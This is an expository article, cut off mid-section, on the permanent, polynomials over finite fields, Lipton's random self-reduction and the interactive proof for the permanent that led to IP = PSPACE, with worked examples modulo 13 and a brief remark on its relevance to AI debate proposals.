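# From the permanent's self-reducibility to interactive proofs and IP = PSPACE

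## Background: the permanent, polynomials over finite fields, and interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a powerful prover to check claims it has no reason to trust. The verifier can carry out only fast computations, but it may choose its questions by tossing coins. Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, took up the idea in the mid-1980s. For a few years interactive proofs looked like a small improvement on written ones. Then, in December 1989, researchers showed that such a verifier can check the answer to any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Theorists write this result as IP = PSPACE. Its proof grew out of work on the permanent, an old function of matrices, and rests on an elementary fact about polynomials.

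The subject matters to AI safety because proposals for checking AI systems that are more capable than their human supervisors cite these theorems. In the best known of these proposals, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge.

### The permanent

Take a matrix with n rows and n columns. Pick n entries so that every row and every column supplies exactly one, and multiply them together. There are n! ways to pick, and the permanent is the sum of all n! products:

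per(A) = Σ a(1,σ(1)) · a(2,σ(2)) · … · a(n,σ(n)),

where σ runs over the permutations of 1, …, n. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) there are two products, 1·4 and 2·3, so the permanent is 10. The determinant has the same products but puts a minus sign in front of half of them, which here gives 4 − 6 = −2.

If all the entries are 0 or 1, the permanent counts complete assignments of workers to jobs, which graph theorists call perfect matchings. The rows stand for workers and the columns for jobs, with a 1 wherever the worker can do the job. Each product in the permanent is 1 if the chosen entries give every worker a different job that he or she can do, and 0 otherwise, so the sum of the products is the number of complete assignments. For example, if two workers can each do both of two jobs, there are two possible assignments. The corresponding matrix is the all-ones matrix of size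 two, which has permanent 2 and determinant 0.

The missing minus signs greatly affect the time needed to compute the permanent. Elimination computes a determinant in on the order of n³ steps by subtracting multiples of one row from the others until everything below the diagonal is zero, then multiplying along the diagonal. This works because subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, but it can change the permanent. In the example, subtracting three times the first row from the second gives the rows (1, 2) and (0, −2). The determinant is still −2, but the permanent falls from 10 to −2. Valiant (1979), in *The Complexity of Computing the Permanent*, traced the change to an extra term, a multiple of the permanent of a matrix with two equal rows. Here that term is −3 times the permanent of the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (1, 2), or −12. The corresponding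 term for a determinant is zero because the minus signs make the products cancel in pairs when two rows are equal.

All known exact methods of computing the permanent of a general matrix take exponential time. The classical formulas need about n·2ⁿ operations. *Get Permanent Results Faster by Counting Stars* (2026) reduces the base of the exponential from 2 to 2 − 10⁻⁴⁰. This answers Donald Knuth's old question of whether fewer than 2ⁿ operations can suffice, though the improvement is too small to matter in practice.

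There has been recent progress on proving that no fast method exists. Valiant conjectured in 1979 that a circuit made only of additions and multiplications cannot compute the permanent with a polynomial number of operations, that is, with at most n^k for some fixed k. This conjecture is called VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic proved it on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI did the same a few hours later. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the circuit needs at least 2 to the power c·(log n)^(4/3) operations for some constant c > 0, which exceeds every polynomial but is far below 2ⁿ. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* overstated the theorem by saying that it makes computing the permanent in polynomial time impossible. A program can also inspect the individual bits of its numbers, and Lance Fortnow, who helped develop the interactive proof for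 the permanent, cautions in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that circuits of additions and multiplications could be much weaker than ordinary ones. It is still unknown whether an ordinary program can compute the permanent in polynomial time.

Randomized algorithms can approximate the permanent of a matrix without negative entries to any desired relative accuracy in polynomial time. *An Õ(n³)-time FPRAS for the Permanent* (2026) gives an algorithm that takes only about n³ steps when the entries are 0 and 1. The exact value is harder to compute, and this is the value the prover will claim to know.

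### Polynomials over a finite field

A finite field is a finite set of numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The standard example is the set of numbers 0, 1, …, p − 1 for a prime p, where we keep only the remainder on division by p after each operation. Modulo 7, for instance, 5 + 4 = 2 and 5·4 = 6. Since 3·5 = 15 leaves remainder 1, dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5.

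The modulus must be prime so that the integers modulo it form a field. Modulo 6, the product 2·3 is 0, so neither 2 nor 3 has an inverse, and the quadratic x(x − 1) has four roots (0, 1, 3 and 4), whereas a quadratic over a field has at most two. The integers modulo 2 also form a field, but it is no use here because plus and minus are the same modulo 2, which makes the permanent equal to the determinant.

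The permanent of an n × n 0-1 matrix is at most n!, so computing it modulo a prime p larger than n! gives its exact value. Such a prime needs only about n·log n digits, so a computer can easily do arithmetic with it.

Now the fact on which the whole subject depends. **Two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most d, agree on at most d points of the field.**

This follows from interpolation, as Rao (2012) explains in *Interactive Proofs*. For any d + 1 points and any values at those points, exactly one polynomial of degree at most d takes those values. (For d = 1, this means that two points determine a line.) So two polynomials of degree at most d that agree on d + 1 points must be the same polynomial.

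The polynomials x² + 1 and 3x − 1 differ by x² − 3x + 2 = (x − 1)(x − 2), so they agree only at 1 and 2. Modulo 7, evaluating both at a random point fails to distinguish them with probability 2/7. Modulo 1,000,003, they still agree at only two points, so the probability falls to about two in a million. In general, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at a random point modulo a prime p with probability at most d/p. The polynomials are usually said to have low degree when d is much smaller than p.

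Without this structure, two tables of p values can differ in a single entry, so a prover can lie about one entry and a check at a random position will catch the lie with probability only 1/p. A wrong low-degree polynomial, by contrast, differs from the correct one at almost every point.

The same holds for polynomials in many variables, where the degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, counting repetitions, so x²y has degree 3. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, if a polynomial of degree d is not identically zero, it is zero with probability at most d/p at a point whose coordinates are chosen independently and uniformly from the field. Applying the lemma to the difference of two distinct polynomials of degree at most d shows that they agree at such a point with probability at most d/p.

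The proof is by induction on the number of variables. If k is the highest power of the first variable that occurs in the polynomial, the coefficient of that power is a nonzero polynomial in the remaining variables, of degree at most d − k. By induction, random values for those variables make this coefficient zero with probability at most (d − k)/p. If it is not zero, substituting those values leaves a polynomial of degree k in the first variable alone, and a random value is a root with probability at most k/p. The two bounds add up to d/p.

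The bound does not depend on the number of variables, so the lemma is useful for the permanent, which has degree only n although it is a polynomial in all n² matrix entries.

### Complexity classes

A problem is considered tractable if an algorithm solves it in polynomial time, and P is the class of tractable yes-or-no problems. The later sections use six more classes.

| Class | Contents | One problem |
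|---|---|---|
| NP | Yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time algorithm can check | Can three colors color this graph so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color? |
| coNP | The same with yes and no exchanged: the no answers have short proofs | Is every such coloring with three colors impossible? |
| #P | Functions that count the short proofs | How many true-or-false assignments satisfy this logical formula? |
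| Polynomial hierarchy | Problems with a fixed number of alternations between "there exists" and "for all" | Does there exist a formula of at most k symbols that agrees with this one for all inputs? |
| PSPACE | Problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Is this quantified Boolean formula true? (All its true-or-false variables stand under a "for all" or a "there exists", with no limit on the alternations.) |
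| NEXP | Like NP, but the proof and the time to check it may be exponentially long | Does some assignment satisfy a formula with exponentially many clauses, when a short program produces any clause on request? |

NP and coNP look symmetrical but are not known to be equal. A valid coloring of a graph is easy to exhibit, but the absence of one is a claim about all colorings, and nobody knows how to give a short proof of it in general. Both classes lie inside the polynomial hierarchy, which lies inside PSPACE, which lies inside NEXP. Theorists generally believe that these classes differ, though even P versus NP is unsettled.

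Some of the hard problems have turned out to be easier than people supposed. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports an OpenAI algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments of an AND of fixed-length clauses in less than exponential time. With n variables, the exponent is about n·log log n/√(log n), whereas researchers had expected a constant times n. The running time still grows faster than every polynomial, so the result does not change the classes in the table.

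A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in the class. Valiant proved in 1979 that the permanent of 0-1 matrices is #P-complete. This was surprising because finding one perfect matching, or showing that there is none, takes polynomial time, yet counting the matchings is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

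Valiant's proof turns a logical formula into a matrix with entries between −1 and 3. Each satisfying assignment contributes the same power of 4 to the permanent, and all other contributions cancel. Dividing the permanent by that power gives the number of satisfying assignments. Further steps convert the matrix into one whose entries are all 0 or 1.

Babai's 1990 essay *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* illustrates the use of this with a fable. King Arthur wants to seat his 150 knights around a table so that no two neighbors will fight. The magician Merlin can see that no such seating exists, but he has no short way to prove it. By Valiant's theorem, he can convert the question into a matrix whose permanent is zero exactly when there is no seating. In Babai's telling, the matrix has more than a hundred million rows. If Merlin could convince Arthur of the value of a permanent,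 he could convince him that the seating is impossible.

Seinosuke Toda proved in 1989 that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy if it can query a #P function. So #P is at least as hard as the whole hierarchy, and by Valiant's theorem the permanent is too.

### Proofs with questions and coins

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently László Babai, defined interactive proofs in the mid-1980s. The verifier is a randomized algorithm that runs in polynomial time, while the prover may have unlimited computing power. They exchange messages, and then the verifier accepts or rejects. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class IP if some verifier meets two conditions. The first, completeness, is that when the answer is yes, some prover makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3. The second, soundness, is that when the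 answer is no, every prover makes the verifier accept with probability at most 1/3.

The probabilities come from the verifier's coins, so the guarantee requires no assumption about the prover's honesty or any limit on its abilities. The numbers 2/3 and 1/3 are a convention, since repeating the exchange many times and taking the majority verdict reduces the error exponentially. The soundness error cannot reach zero, though. Arora and Barak (2007) note in *Computational Complexity* that a verifier who never accepts a false claim can handle only the problems in NP.

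Interaction also adds no power beyond NP if the verifier tosses no coins. The prover can then predict every question, write out the whole conversation in advance and send it to the verifier. The verifier checks that it would have asked those questions and accepted at the end. The transcript therefore serves as a written proof, so the problem is in NP.

Graph non-isomorphism is the standard small example of what the two ingredients achieve together. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the vertices of one produces the other. A proof that they are isomorphic is easy to write, since the renumbering itself will do. Arora and Barak present the opposite claim, that no renumbering works, as a problem in IP with no known short written proof. The verifier proceeds as follows:

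1. It tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs and keeps the choice secret.
2. It renumbers the vertices of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. It asks which of the two graphs this was, and accepts if the prover answers correctly.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful prover can tell which one the verifier renumbered and always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, a random renumbering of the first has the same distribution as a random renumbering of the second. The message then contains no information about the coin, so the prover is right with probability at most 1/2, however much computing power it has. The probability that a prover with a false claim answers twenty rounds correctly is less than one in a million.

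The method relies on a secret coin, since a prover who could see it would pass every time. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that every problem in IP also has an interactive proof in which the verifier reveals its coins as it tosses them, with at most two more messages than the original proof. The prover must still not know the results of future tosses.

### The view before December 1989

IP was known early on to lie inside PSPACE, because a computer with enough time and a polynomial amount of memory can work through every possible conversation and find the prover's best strategy. IP also contains NP, because a written proof is a conversation with one message. These bounds left a wide range, and most theorists thought IP was close to NP. Babai had seen it as a "slight" randomized extension of NP and thought it plausible that IP did not even include coNP. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive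 Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) describes this as the general belief.

There were reasons to doubt that interactive proofs could handle all of coNP. The secret-coin protocol for graph non-isomorphism relies on a symmetry in the problem, and a typical coNP problem, such as showing that a graph can't be colored with a given number of colors, has no such symmetry. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos had also shown that if conversations with a fixed number of rounds sufficed for all of coNP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which few people believed. Their result did not cover conversations whose number of rounds grows with the input.

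The evidence against longer conversations involved oracles. An oracle is a black box that answers questions in one step. A theorem relativizes if it stays true when every party, including the prover and verifier, gets the same arbitrary oracle. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) uses the example of P and NP, which are equal relative to some oracles and different relative to others. No argument that relativizes can therefore settle whether P equals NP. Fortnow and Sipser had built an oracle relative to which coNP does not have interactive proofs, so any proof that IP contains coNP would have to use a method that does not relativize.

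Fortnow recalls in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that when he wrote his thesis in 1989, nobody had any idea whether several provers who cannot communicate were more powerful than one. Relative to the Fortnow–Sipser oracle, some coNP problems have no interactive proof even with several provers. Toda's theorem, then a few months old, had made the permanent look even less approachable, since an interactive proof for it would give one for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. Babai wrote that it took "considerable courage" even to try. Noam Nisan tried in November 1989, guided by an observation about programs that compute the permanent correctly on most matrices but not all.

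## Computing the permanent of any matrix from answers on random matrices

Suppose a program correctly computes the permanent modulo a prime p for most n × n matrices, but nobody knows which ones it gets wrong. Richard Lipton observed that a user can still, with high probability, find the permanent of any matrix A by running the program on n + 1 other matrices, even if the program is wrong on A itself. According to O'Donnell's *A history of the PCP Theorem*, Lipton's paper, *New Directions in Testing*, was one of several works circulating in 1989 that Nisan built on. It was published in 1991 in a volume that Joan Feigenbaum co-edited.

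Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld were then working on the same kind of problem. They looked for pairs of procedures: a tester that checks that a program is right on most inputs, and a corrector that uses such a program to get the right answer on every input with high probability. Multiplication by a constant c modulo p has a simple corrector. It finds c·x by choosing a random number r, running the program on x + r and on r, and subtracting the second answer from the first. Both x + r and r are uniformly random, whatever x is, so if the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, the result is wrong with probability at most 2%. Lund and colleagues say that this work and Lipton's paper inspired their interactive proof.

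### Hiding a question from the machines that answer it

Lipton's method came from a problem about secrecy. A weak computer must find the value of a hard function on a private input by using more powerful machines that can compute the function, without revealing the input to them. Martín Abadi, Feigenbaum and Joe Kilian had shown that one powerful machine is not enough if the function is NP-hard, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, recount that Ronald Rivest then asked whether several machines would be enough. Donald Beaver and Feigenbaum proved that n + 1 machines suffice for any yes-or-no function of n bits, provided that the machines cannot communicate with one another.

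Beaver, Feigenbaum and colleagues give the full construction in *Security with Low Communication Overhead*. The weak computer first replaces the function with a polynomial over a finite field that has degree at most n and agrees with the function on zeros and ones. The exclusive-or of two bits, for instance, becomes x + y − 2xy. The computer then draws a line in a random direction through its private input, picks n + 1 other points on the line, and sends one to each machine. Each machine returns the polynomial's value at its point. On the line, the polynomial has one variable and degree at most n, so the n + 1 values determine it and the computer can calculate its value at the private input.

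Each machine receives a uniformly random point, which contains no information about the input except its length. Two machines could recover the input by comparing their points, because two points determine the line.

The scheme protects the secret but does not check the answers. Beaver, Feigenbaum and Shoup point out in *Hiding Instances in Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (1991) that the weak computer still has to trust the machines to answer correctly. Lipton used the construction with one program in place of the n + 1 machines, and he was concerned with errors rather than secrecy. If every question is uniformly random, the program is no more likely to be wrong on it than on any other random input, even if it is always wrong on the input of interest.

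Feigenbaum and Fortnow credit Lipton with first stating the method in terms of polynomials and with noticing that it applies directly to the permanent. The permanent is already a polynomial of low degree, so it need not be replaced by another function. Theorists call the method a random *self*-reduction because it computes the permanent of one matrix from the permanents of random matrices.

### The permanent along a random line

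*Lecture 14* (Rao, 2020) gives the procedure for an n × n matrix A with entries modulo p. The procedure needs n + 1 different nonzero numbers modulo p, so p must be at least n + 2.

1. Choose a matrix B by drawing each entry independently and uniformly from the field.
2. Ask the program for the permanents of A + B, A + 2B, …, A + (n + 1)B.
3. Find the polynomial of degree at most n that takes these values at x = 1, 2, …, n + 1, and output its value at x = 0.

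Let f(x) be the permanent of A + xB, so that f(0) is the permanent of A. Every entry of A + xB has the form a + bx, and the permanent has degree n in the entries, so f is a polynomial in x of degree at most n. The permanent of a 20 × 20 matrix is a sum of about 2.4 quintillion products, but correct values of f at 21 different points are enough to determine f, and therefore f(0).

Each question A + xB is a uniformly random matrix, whatever A is. If x is not zero, multiplying by x modulo a prime only rearranges the elements of the field, so xB is as random as B. Adding the fixed matrix A rearranges them again, so every matrix remains equally likely.

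Take p = 13, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), as before, and suppose that the random matrix B has rows (5, 1) and (2, 7). Then

f(x) = (1 + 5x)(4 + 7x) + (2 + x)(3 + 2x) = 10 + 34x + 37x²,

which is 10 + 8x + 11x² modulo 13. The user does not know this polynomial and asks three questions.

| x | Rows of A + xB, modulo 13 | Permanent, modulo 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 3), (5, 11) | 3 |
| 2 | (11, 4), (7, 5) | 5 |
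| 3 | (3, 5), (9, 12) | 3 |

Every polynomial of degree at most 2 satisfies f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). Here this gives 9 − 15 + 3 = −3, which is 10 modulo 13, the permanent of A. For an n × n matrix, f(i) is multiplied by the binomial coefficient C(n + 1, i), the number of ways to choose i things from n + 1, with a plus sign if i is odd and a minus sign if i is even.

Each question is random, but the questions are not independent, since doubling the first matrix in the table and subtracting the second gives A. This dependence is harmless when the program handles each question separately, but it will matter when a prover answers them.

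### How many errors the method tolerates

Let δ be the fraction of n × n matrices modulo p on which the program is wrong. Each question is a uniformly random matrix, so the program answers it wrongly with probability δ. The probability that at least one of the n + 1 answers is wrong is at most the sum of these probabilities, (n + 1)δ, even if the questions depend on one another. The procedure returns the permanent of A whenever all the answers are right, which happens with probability at least 1 − (n + 1)δ.

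If δ is 1/(3(n + 1)), the procedure succeeds with probability at least 2/3. For 100 × 100 matrices, this allows the program to be wrong on one matrix in 303. The probability is only over the choice of B, so the guarantee holds for every A, including those on which the program always fails.

Those failures can include every matrix of interest. Suppose the program is wrong on all sixteen 2 × 2 matrices of zeros and ones, whose permanents count perfect matchings, and right on all others. There are 28,561 matrices of this size modulo 13, so δ is about 0.06%. The procedure can still find the permanent of a 0-1 matrix by running the program on three random matrices, and it fails with probability below 0.2%.

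The user can make failure still less likely by repeating the procedure with a new B each time and taking the most common result. The bound guarantees that a single run is right with probability at least 3/4 when δ is at most 1/(4(n + 1)). Feigenbaum and Fortnow calculate that 24t runs then reduce the probability of error to at most 2 to the power −t. With t = 20, 480 runs bring it below one in a million. If the program is wrong on A, running it on A itself 480 times would not help, because it would return the same wrong answer every time.

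The reduction also shows that permanents of random matrices are about as hard to compute as those of the worst matrices. If a polynomial-time program could compute the permanent for all but a fraction 1/(3(n + 1)) of matrices, then a randomized polynomial-time algorithm could compute it for all of them and, by Valiant's theorem, could compute every function in #P. The same is true if the program is always right and has polynomial average running time, but is occasionally very slow. The procedure can stop the program after 3(n + 1) times its average running time and treat that case as an error. This happens on at most a fraction 1/(3(n + 1)) of matrices, because otherwise the average would be higher.

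Few hard problems have such a tight link between average-case and worst-case difficulty. Sudan, Redlich and Saraf (2007), in *Lecture 16*, derive this link for any polynomial of degree d over a large enough finite field. With d in place of n, the program may be wrong on about a 1/(3d) fraction of the points. The only property of the permanent they use is its degree.

### From a fixed program to a prover who adapts

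The error bound assumes that the program is right on most matrices and that its answer to each question depends only on that question.

Checking that the answers are consistent does not establish that they are right. Suppose the program computes determinants by mistake. The determinant is also a polynomial of degree n in the entries, so its values along any line fit a polynomial of degree at most n. In the example, the program would answer 12, 1 and 4, and interpolation would return 11, which is the determinant of A, −2, modulo 13. The program would answer a fourth question with 8, which lies on the same quadratic. Yet this program is wrong on 85% of the 2 × 2 matrices modulo 13.

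A user can rule out such a program by testing it on random matrices whose permanents are known. This is easy for 2 × 2 matrices, but large ones require another way to check the answers. Babai describes how the interactive proof for the permanent later provided one, with the program as the prover. If the program passes enough tests, the user can be confident that δ is small. The matrices along the line are also random, so the program will probably compute their permanents correctly too.

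This inference needs the second assumption. A program that stored earlier questions could do well on the tests and badly afterward, but the user can prevent this by restarting it before every question. Nobody can restart a prover. Lund and colleagues define a prover as any function that maps the original input and all the questions so far to an answer. It may answer the same question differently in different conversations, so there is no fixed set of matrices on which it is wrong, and δ is undefined.

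Suppose that a prover wants to convince the verifier that the permanent of A is 7 modulo 13, when it is really 10. The prover knows A, because the claim is about A. The first question, A + B, therefore reveals B, and from then on the prover can tell where on the line each question lies. It chooses the polynomial

g(x) = 7 + 6x + 3x²

and answers every question from it. The answers at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 5 and 0. The first two are correct. Only the third is a lie, and it is enough to make the interpolation return 7.

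Any three answers would pass, since some polynomial of degree at most 2 goes through any three points. A fourth answer can expose the prover if it doesn't fit that polynomial, but this prover computes every answer from g. The verifier could ask about all twelve nonzero values of x and find no inconsistency. Asking in a random order would not help either, because the prover can measure each later question's position on the line relative to the first, which only rescales x. Its answers still come from a polynomial of degree at most 2 whose value at A is 7.

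Such a prover can also pass the tests that made the fixed program trustworthy, by answering correctly on unrelated random matrices and starting to lie when it recognizes a line through A. Nisan's first interactive proof for the permanent used several provers who could not communicate. Babai explains that such a separation can help because, if one prover must match the answers of another who has not seen the earlier questions, both are under pressure to answer as a "fixed (but unreliable) oracle" would. A verifier with only one prover cannot make this comparison.

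Since g has the wrong value at x = 0, it differs from f and can agree with it on at most n points. Here g is right at x = 1 and x = 2 and wrong at the other ten nonzero points. Suppose the verifier makes the prover commit to all the coefficients of g, then picks a nonzero point at random and learns the true permanent there. The verifier catches the lie with probability 10/12 in this example, and in general with probability at least 1 − n/(p − 1), which is almost 1 when p is larger than n!.

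But the verifier has no way to learn the true permanent at that point. It would have to compute the permanent of a random n × n matrix, which Lipton's reduction shows is no easier in general than computing the permanent of A. An interactive proof with a single prover therefore had to avoid that computation.

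## The interactive proof for the permanent

Nisan got around the difficulty by questioning several provers who could not communicate. On 27 November 1989 he emailed a few colleagues a draft proving that such provers can establish the value of a permanent. Nisan then went on vacation in South America, according to O'Donnell.

The draft also suggested that one prover might be enough. Nisan's theorem showed that several provers can do something that is impossible for them relative to the Fortnow–Sipser oracle, so the oracle was no longer a good reason to think that a single prover would fail.

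Fortnow, then a first-year assistant professor at the University of Chicago, looked for a single-prover version with Carsten Lund, a graduate student, and Howard Karloff, who had the office across from his. In *Breaking Walls* (2009), Fortnow recalls Lund walking into his office to ask why his protocol for the permanent didn't work, when in fact it did. Babai dates the protocol to 11 December. On 13 December Fortnow emailed a short paper to about three dozen people. Nisan was a coauthor because he had agreed to merge his now weaker result into it. Theorists normally list authors alphabetically, but Lund came first because he had made the key step. In *Ordering Authors* (2003), Fortnow regrets this decision because it confused people who cited the paper.

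Adi Shamir was on the mailing list, and thirteen days later he announced the extension to PSPACE. Toda was not on the list, although Ken (2012), in *The Speed of Communication*, names Toda's theorem as one of the results that prompted the work.

### Expand and Shrink

The prover claims that an n × n matrix A of zeros and ones has permanent s. It begins by naming a prime p between n! and 2·n!, which always exists, and giving a short proof that p is prime. The verifier needs that proof because low-degree polynomials can have too many roots modulo a composite number. All further arithmetic is modulo p.

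The verifier keeps a list of claims, each giving the permanent of some matrix. The list starts with only the claim about A. The verifier then changes it with two operations, which Lund and colleagues call Expand and Shrink.

Expand replaces a claim about an r × r matrix B with r claims about smaller matrices. It uses the formula

per(B) = b(1,1)·per(B₁) + b(1,2)·per(B₂) + … + b(1,r)·per(Bᵣ),

where Bᵢ, called a minor, is what remains of B after deleting the first row and column i. The verifier asks for the permanents of all r minors and checks that the answers give the claimed permanent of B. If they don't, it rejects. If they do and the claim about B is false, then at least one of the answers is false too, though the verifier can't tell which. This step involves no chance.

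If the verifier used only Expand, it would end up with n! claims, one for every product in the definition of the permanent, because each of the n minors of A has n − 1 minors of its own, and so on. Shrink prevents this by merging two claims into one. Suppose the claims are that the r × r matrices C and D have permanents c and d.

1. Let f(x) be the permanent of C + x(D − C). This line of matrices passes through C at x = 0 and through D at x = 1, and f is a polynomial of degree at most r.
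2. The verifier asks for all r + 1 coefficients of f. Call the polynomial that the prover sends g.
3. The verifier checks that g(0) = c and g(1) = d, and rejects if either equation fails.
4. The verifier draws a number a uniformly from the field and sends it to the prover. It replaces the two claims with the single claim that C + a(D − C) has permanent g(a).

After r − 1 Shrink steps, the r claims about minors have become one claim about a matrix of size r − 1, and the verifier expands again. This repeats until the claim is about a 1 × 1 matrix. The permanent of such a matrix is its only entry, so the verifier accepts if the claimed value equals that entry.

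If s is the true permanent, a prover who answers every question truthfully passes every check, and the verifier accepts with certainty.

Suppose that at least one of the claims about C and D is false. The true polynomial has f(0) = per(C) and f(1) = per(D). If g passes the check, then g(0) = c and g(1) = d, so g differs from f at 0 or at 1. Since g and f are different polynomials of degree at most r, they agree on at most r points of the field. The new claim is true only if a is one of those points. **A Shrink step therefore turns a false claim into a true one with probability at most r/p.** If the false claim is elsewhere on the list, the step leaves it there.

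The argument puts no limit on the prover's computing power. The prover can work out exactly where g and f agree, and even choose g so that they agree at r points of its choice. But it must send g before the verifier draws a. A prover that starts with a false claim must almost always keep making false claims about smaller and smaller matrices, until it makes one about a single number that the verifier can see.

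### A false claim modulo 13

The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), used earlier, has permanent 10, but the prover claims that it is 11. This example uses p = 13 to keep the numbers readable. If the verifier wanted an exact integer, the prover would normally have to use a larger p for a matrix with these entries.

Deleting the first row and first column leaves the 1 × 1 matrix (4), and deleting the first row and second column leaves (3). The true permanents give 1·4 + 2·3 = 10, which would fail the check, so the prover has to lie about at least one of them. If it states 5 and 3, then 1·5 + 2·3 = 11, and the check succeeds.

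The verifier now merges the two claims. The line from (4) to (3) consists of the matrices (4 − x), so the true polynomial is f(x) = 4 − x. The prover must send a polynomial g of degree at most 1 with g(0) = 5 and g(1) = 3, so it sends g(x) = 5 − 2x, which agrees with f only at x = 1.

If the verifier draws a = 6, the matrix has the entry 4 − 6 = −2, which is 11 modulo 13. The prover's polynomial gives 5 − 12 = −7, which is 6 modulo 13. The values differ, so the verifier rejects. The prover escapes detection only if a = 1, which happens with probability 1/13.

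The prover can do no better with other lies. Any values u and v with u + 2v = 11 pass the first check, so the prover has thirteen pairs to choose from. For twelve of them, the line that the prover must send meets the true line at exactly one value of x. For the pair 0 and 12, the two lines are parallel, so the verifier always catches the prover.

The verifier must draw its random number after the prover has sent its polynomial. If the prover knew in advance that the verifier would draw 6, it could state the minors' permanents as 6 and 9, since 6 + 18 = 24, which is 11 modulo 13. It would then send 6 + 3x. At x = 6 this polynomial also gives 24, or 11 modulo 13, which is the true value there, so the verifier would accept the false permanent.

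### The total error

A full run takes n − 1 Expand steps and n(n − 1)/2 Shrink steps, fewer than n² in all. At each step, the last false claim disappears with probability at most n/p, so the verifier accepts a false value for the permanent with probability below n³/p. For n = 10, p is larger than 10! = 3,628,800, so this probability is under 0.0003. Adding the exact bounds for the 45 Shrink steps gives a tighter bound of 285/p, which is less than 0.0001.

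The error falls quickly as the matrix grows, because n! grows much faster than n³. For a 20 × 20 matrix, the verifier needs 19 Expand steps and 190 Shrink steps. The polynomials in the Shrink steps have degree at most 19, and the verifier's error is at most about 3 in a quadrillion.

The verifier needs such a large prime only to get the exact permanent, not to catch lies. Beame and Lowd (2004), in *IP, PH, and PSPACE*, use a field with more than 10n³ elements, which keeps the error below 1/10 when only the permanent's value in that field matters.

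The verifier also has to produce random numbers modulo p from coin tosses. Tosses yield numbers below a power of two, so the verifier discards any that are p or larger and tries again. If this fails too many times, it accepts. True claims still pass with certainty, and the chance of accepting a false one rises only slightly.

The verifier sends each random number to the prover as soon as it draws it, whereas in the protocol for graph non-isomorphism the verifier keeps its random choices secret.

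### How many rounds the proof needs

The version above takes about n²/2 rounds, each consisting of a question and an answer. Babai reduced this to about n by merging all r minors at once. Just as a line can pass through any two points, a curve whose coordinates are polynomials of degree r − 1 can pass through any r points. The verifier interpolates a curve of matrices that equals B₁ at x = 1, B₂ at x = 2, and so on. Along this curve, the permanent is a polynomial in x of degree at most r(r − 1), still far smaller than p. The prover sends the polynomial's coefficients, and the verifier picks one random point on the curve.

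Beame and Lowd include Expand in the same step. The verifier evaluates the prover's polynomial at 1, 2, …, r to get the stated permanents of the minors, and checks that they give the claimed permanent of B. Each matrix size then needs only one polynomial and one random number, so the protocol has fewer rounds, n − 1 in all, but longer messages. The total error is at most (n³ − n)/(3p).

General results on interactive proofs let the number of rounds be reduced further by any constant factor, so for any ε > 0 there is a version with at most εn rounds. But if the permanent had a protocol with the same number of rounds for all n, Valiant's theorem would give a constant-round protocol for every problem in coNP, and Boppana, Håstad and Zachos had shown that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse.

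Babai gives a short proof of this collapse. Suppose the question is whether some formula of at most k symbols agrees with a given formula on all inputs. The prover could first send such a formula. The claim that the two formulas agree everywhere is in coNP, so by assumption the prover could then establish it in a fixed number of rounds. The same argument works for every question of the form "does there exist a y such that for all z …?".

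Babai had already proved that any interactive proof with a fixed number of rounds can be compressed to two messages, in which the verifier sends random bits and the prover replies. He had also shown that a problem with such a proof can be restated as "for all y, does there exist a z such that …?" So the two orders of "there exists" and "for all" would become interchangeable, and any longer alternation could be shortened, step by step, to two quantifiers.

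Few theorists expect this, so the number of rounds probably has to grow with n. According to Lund and colleagues, theirs was the first interactive proof that seemed to need more than a constant number of rounds. Earlier protocols, such as the one for graph non-isomorphism, took only a few messages.

### What came from the self-reduction

Lipton's procedure and the interactive proof both restrict the permanent to a line of matrices and rely on the restricted function being a low-degree polynomial, but they use randomness in different places.

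Lipton's line starts at A and runs in a random direction, which makes each question uniformly random. Goldreich (2019), in *On the Impact of Cryptography on Complexity Theory*, credits Goldwasser and Micali with first using random self-reductions to establish hardness. They showed that if recognizing squares modulo a composite number is hard in the worst case, it is also hard for random inputs. Like Lipton, they start by supposing that some program usually answers random questions correctly.

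An interactive proof cannot start from that supposition. In a Shrink step, the line passes through two matrices already on the verifier's list, so its direction is not random and the prover knows the whole line. The new idea is that the verifier draws a random point on the line only after the prover has sent every coefficient.

Lund and his coauthors found that the verifier can test the prover's polynomial g at a random point a without knowing the true permanent there, which had seemed necessary. The prover must next prove that g(a) is the correct value.

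On its own, this would only replace one hard permanent with another of the same size. Expand moves the problem to smaller matrices, using the fact that the permanent of a matrix is easy to calculate from the permanents of its minors. The self-reduction never uses this property. The proof system needs both low degree, so that the list stays short, and a reduction to smaller matrices, so that the conversation ends with a permanent the verifier can compute.

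### Checking a program for the permanent

The prover in this protocol only has to answer questions about permanents, so a program that is supposed to compute permanents can take its place. When a Shrink step requires the coefficients of f, the user runs the program on r + 1 matrices along the line and finds f by interpolation. The user draws the random point only after this.

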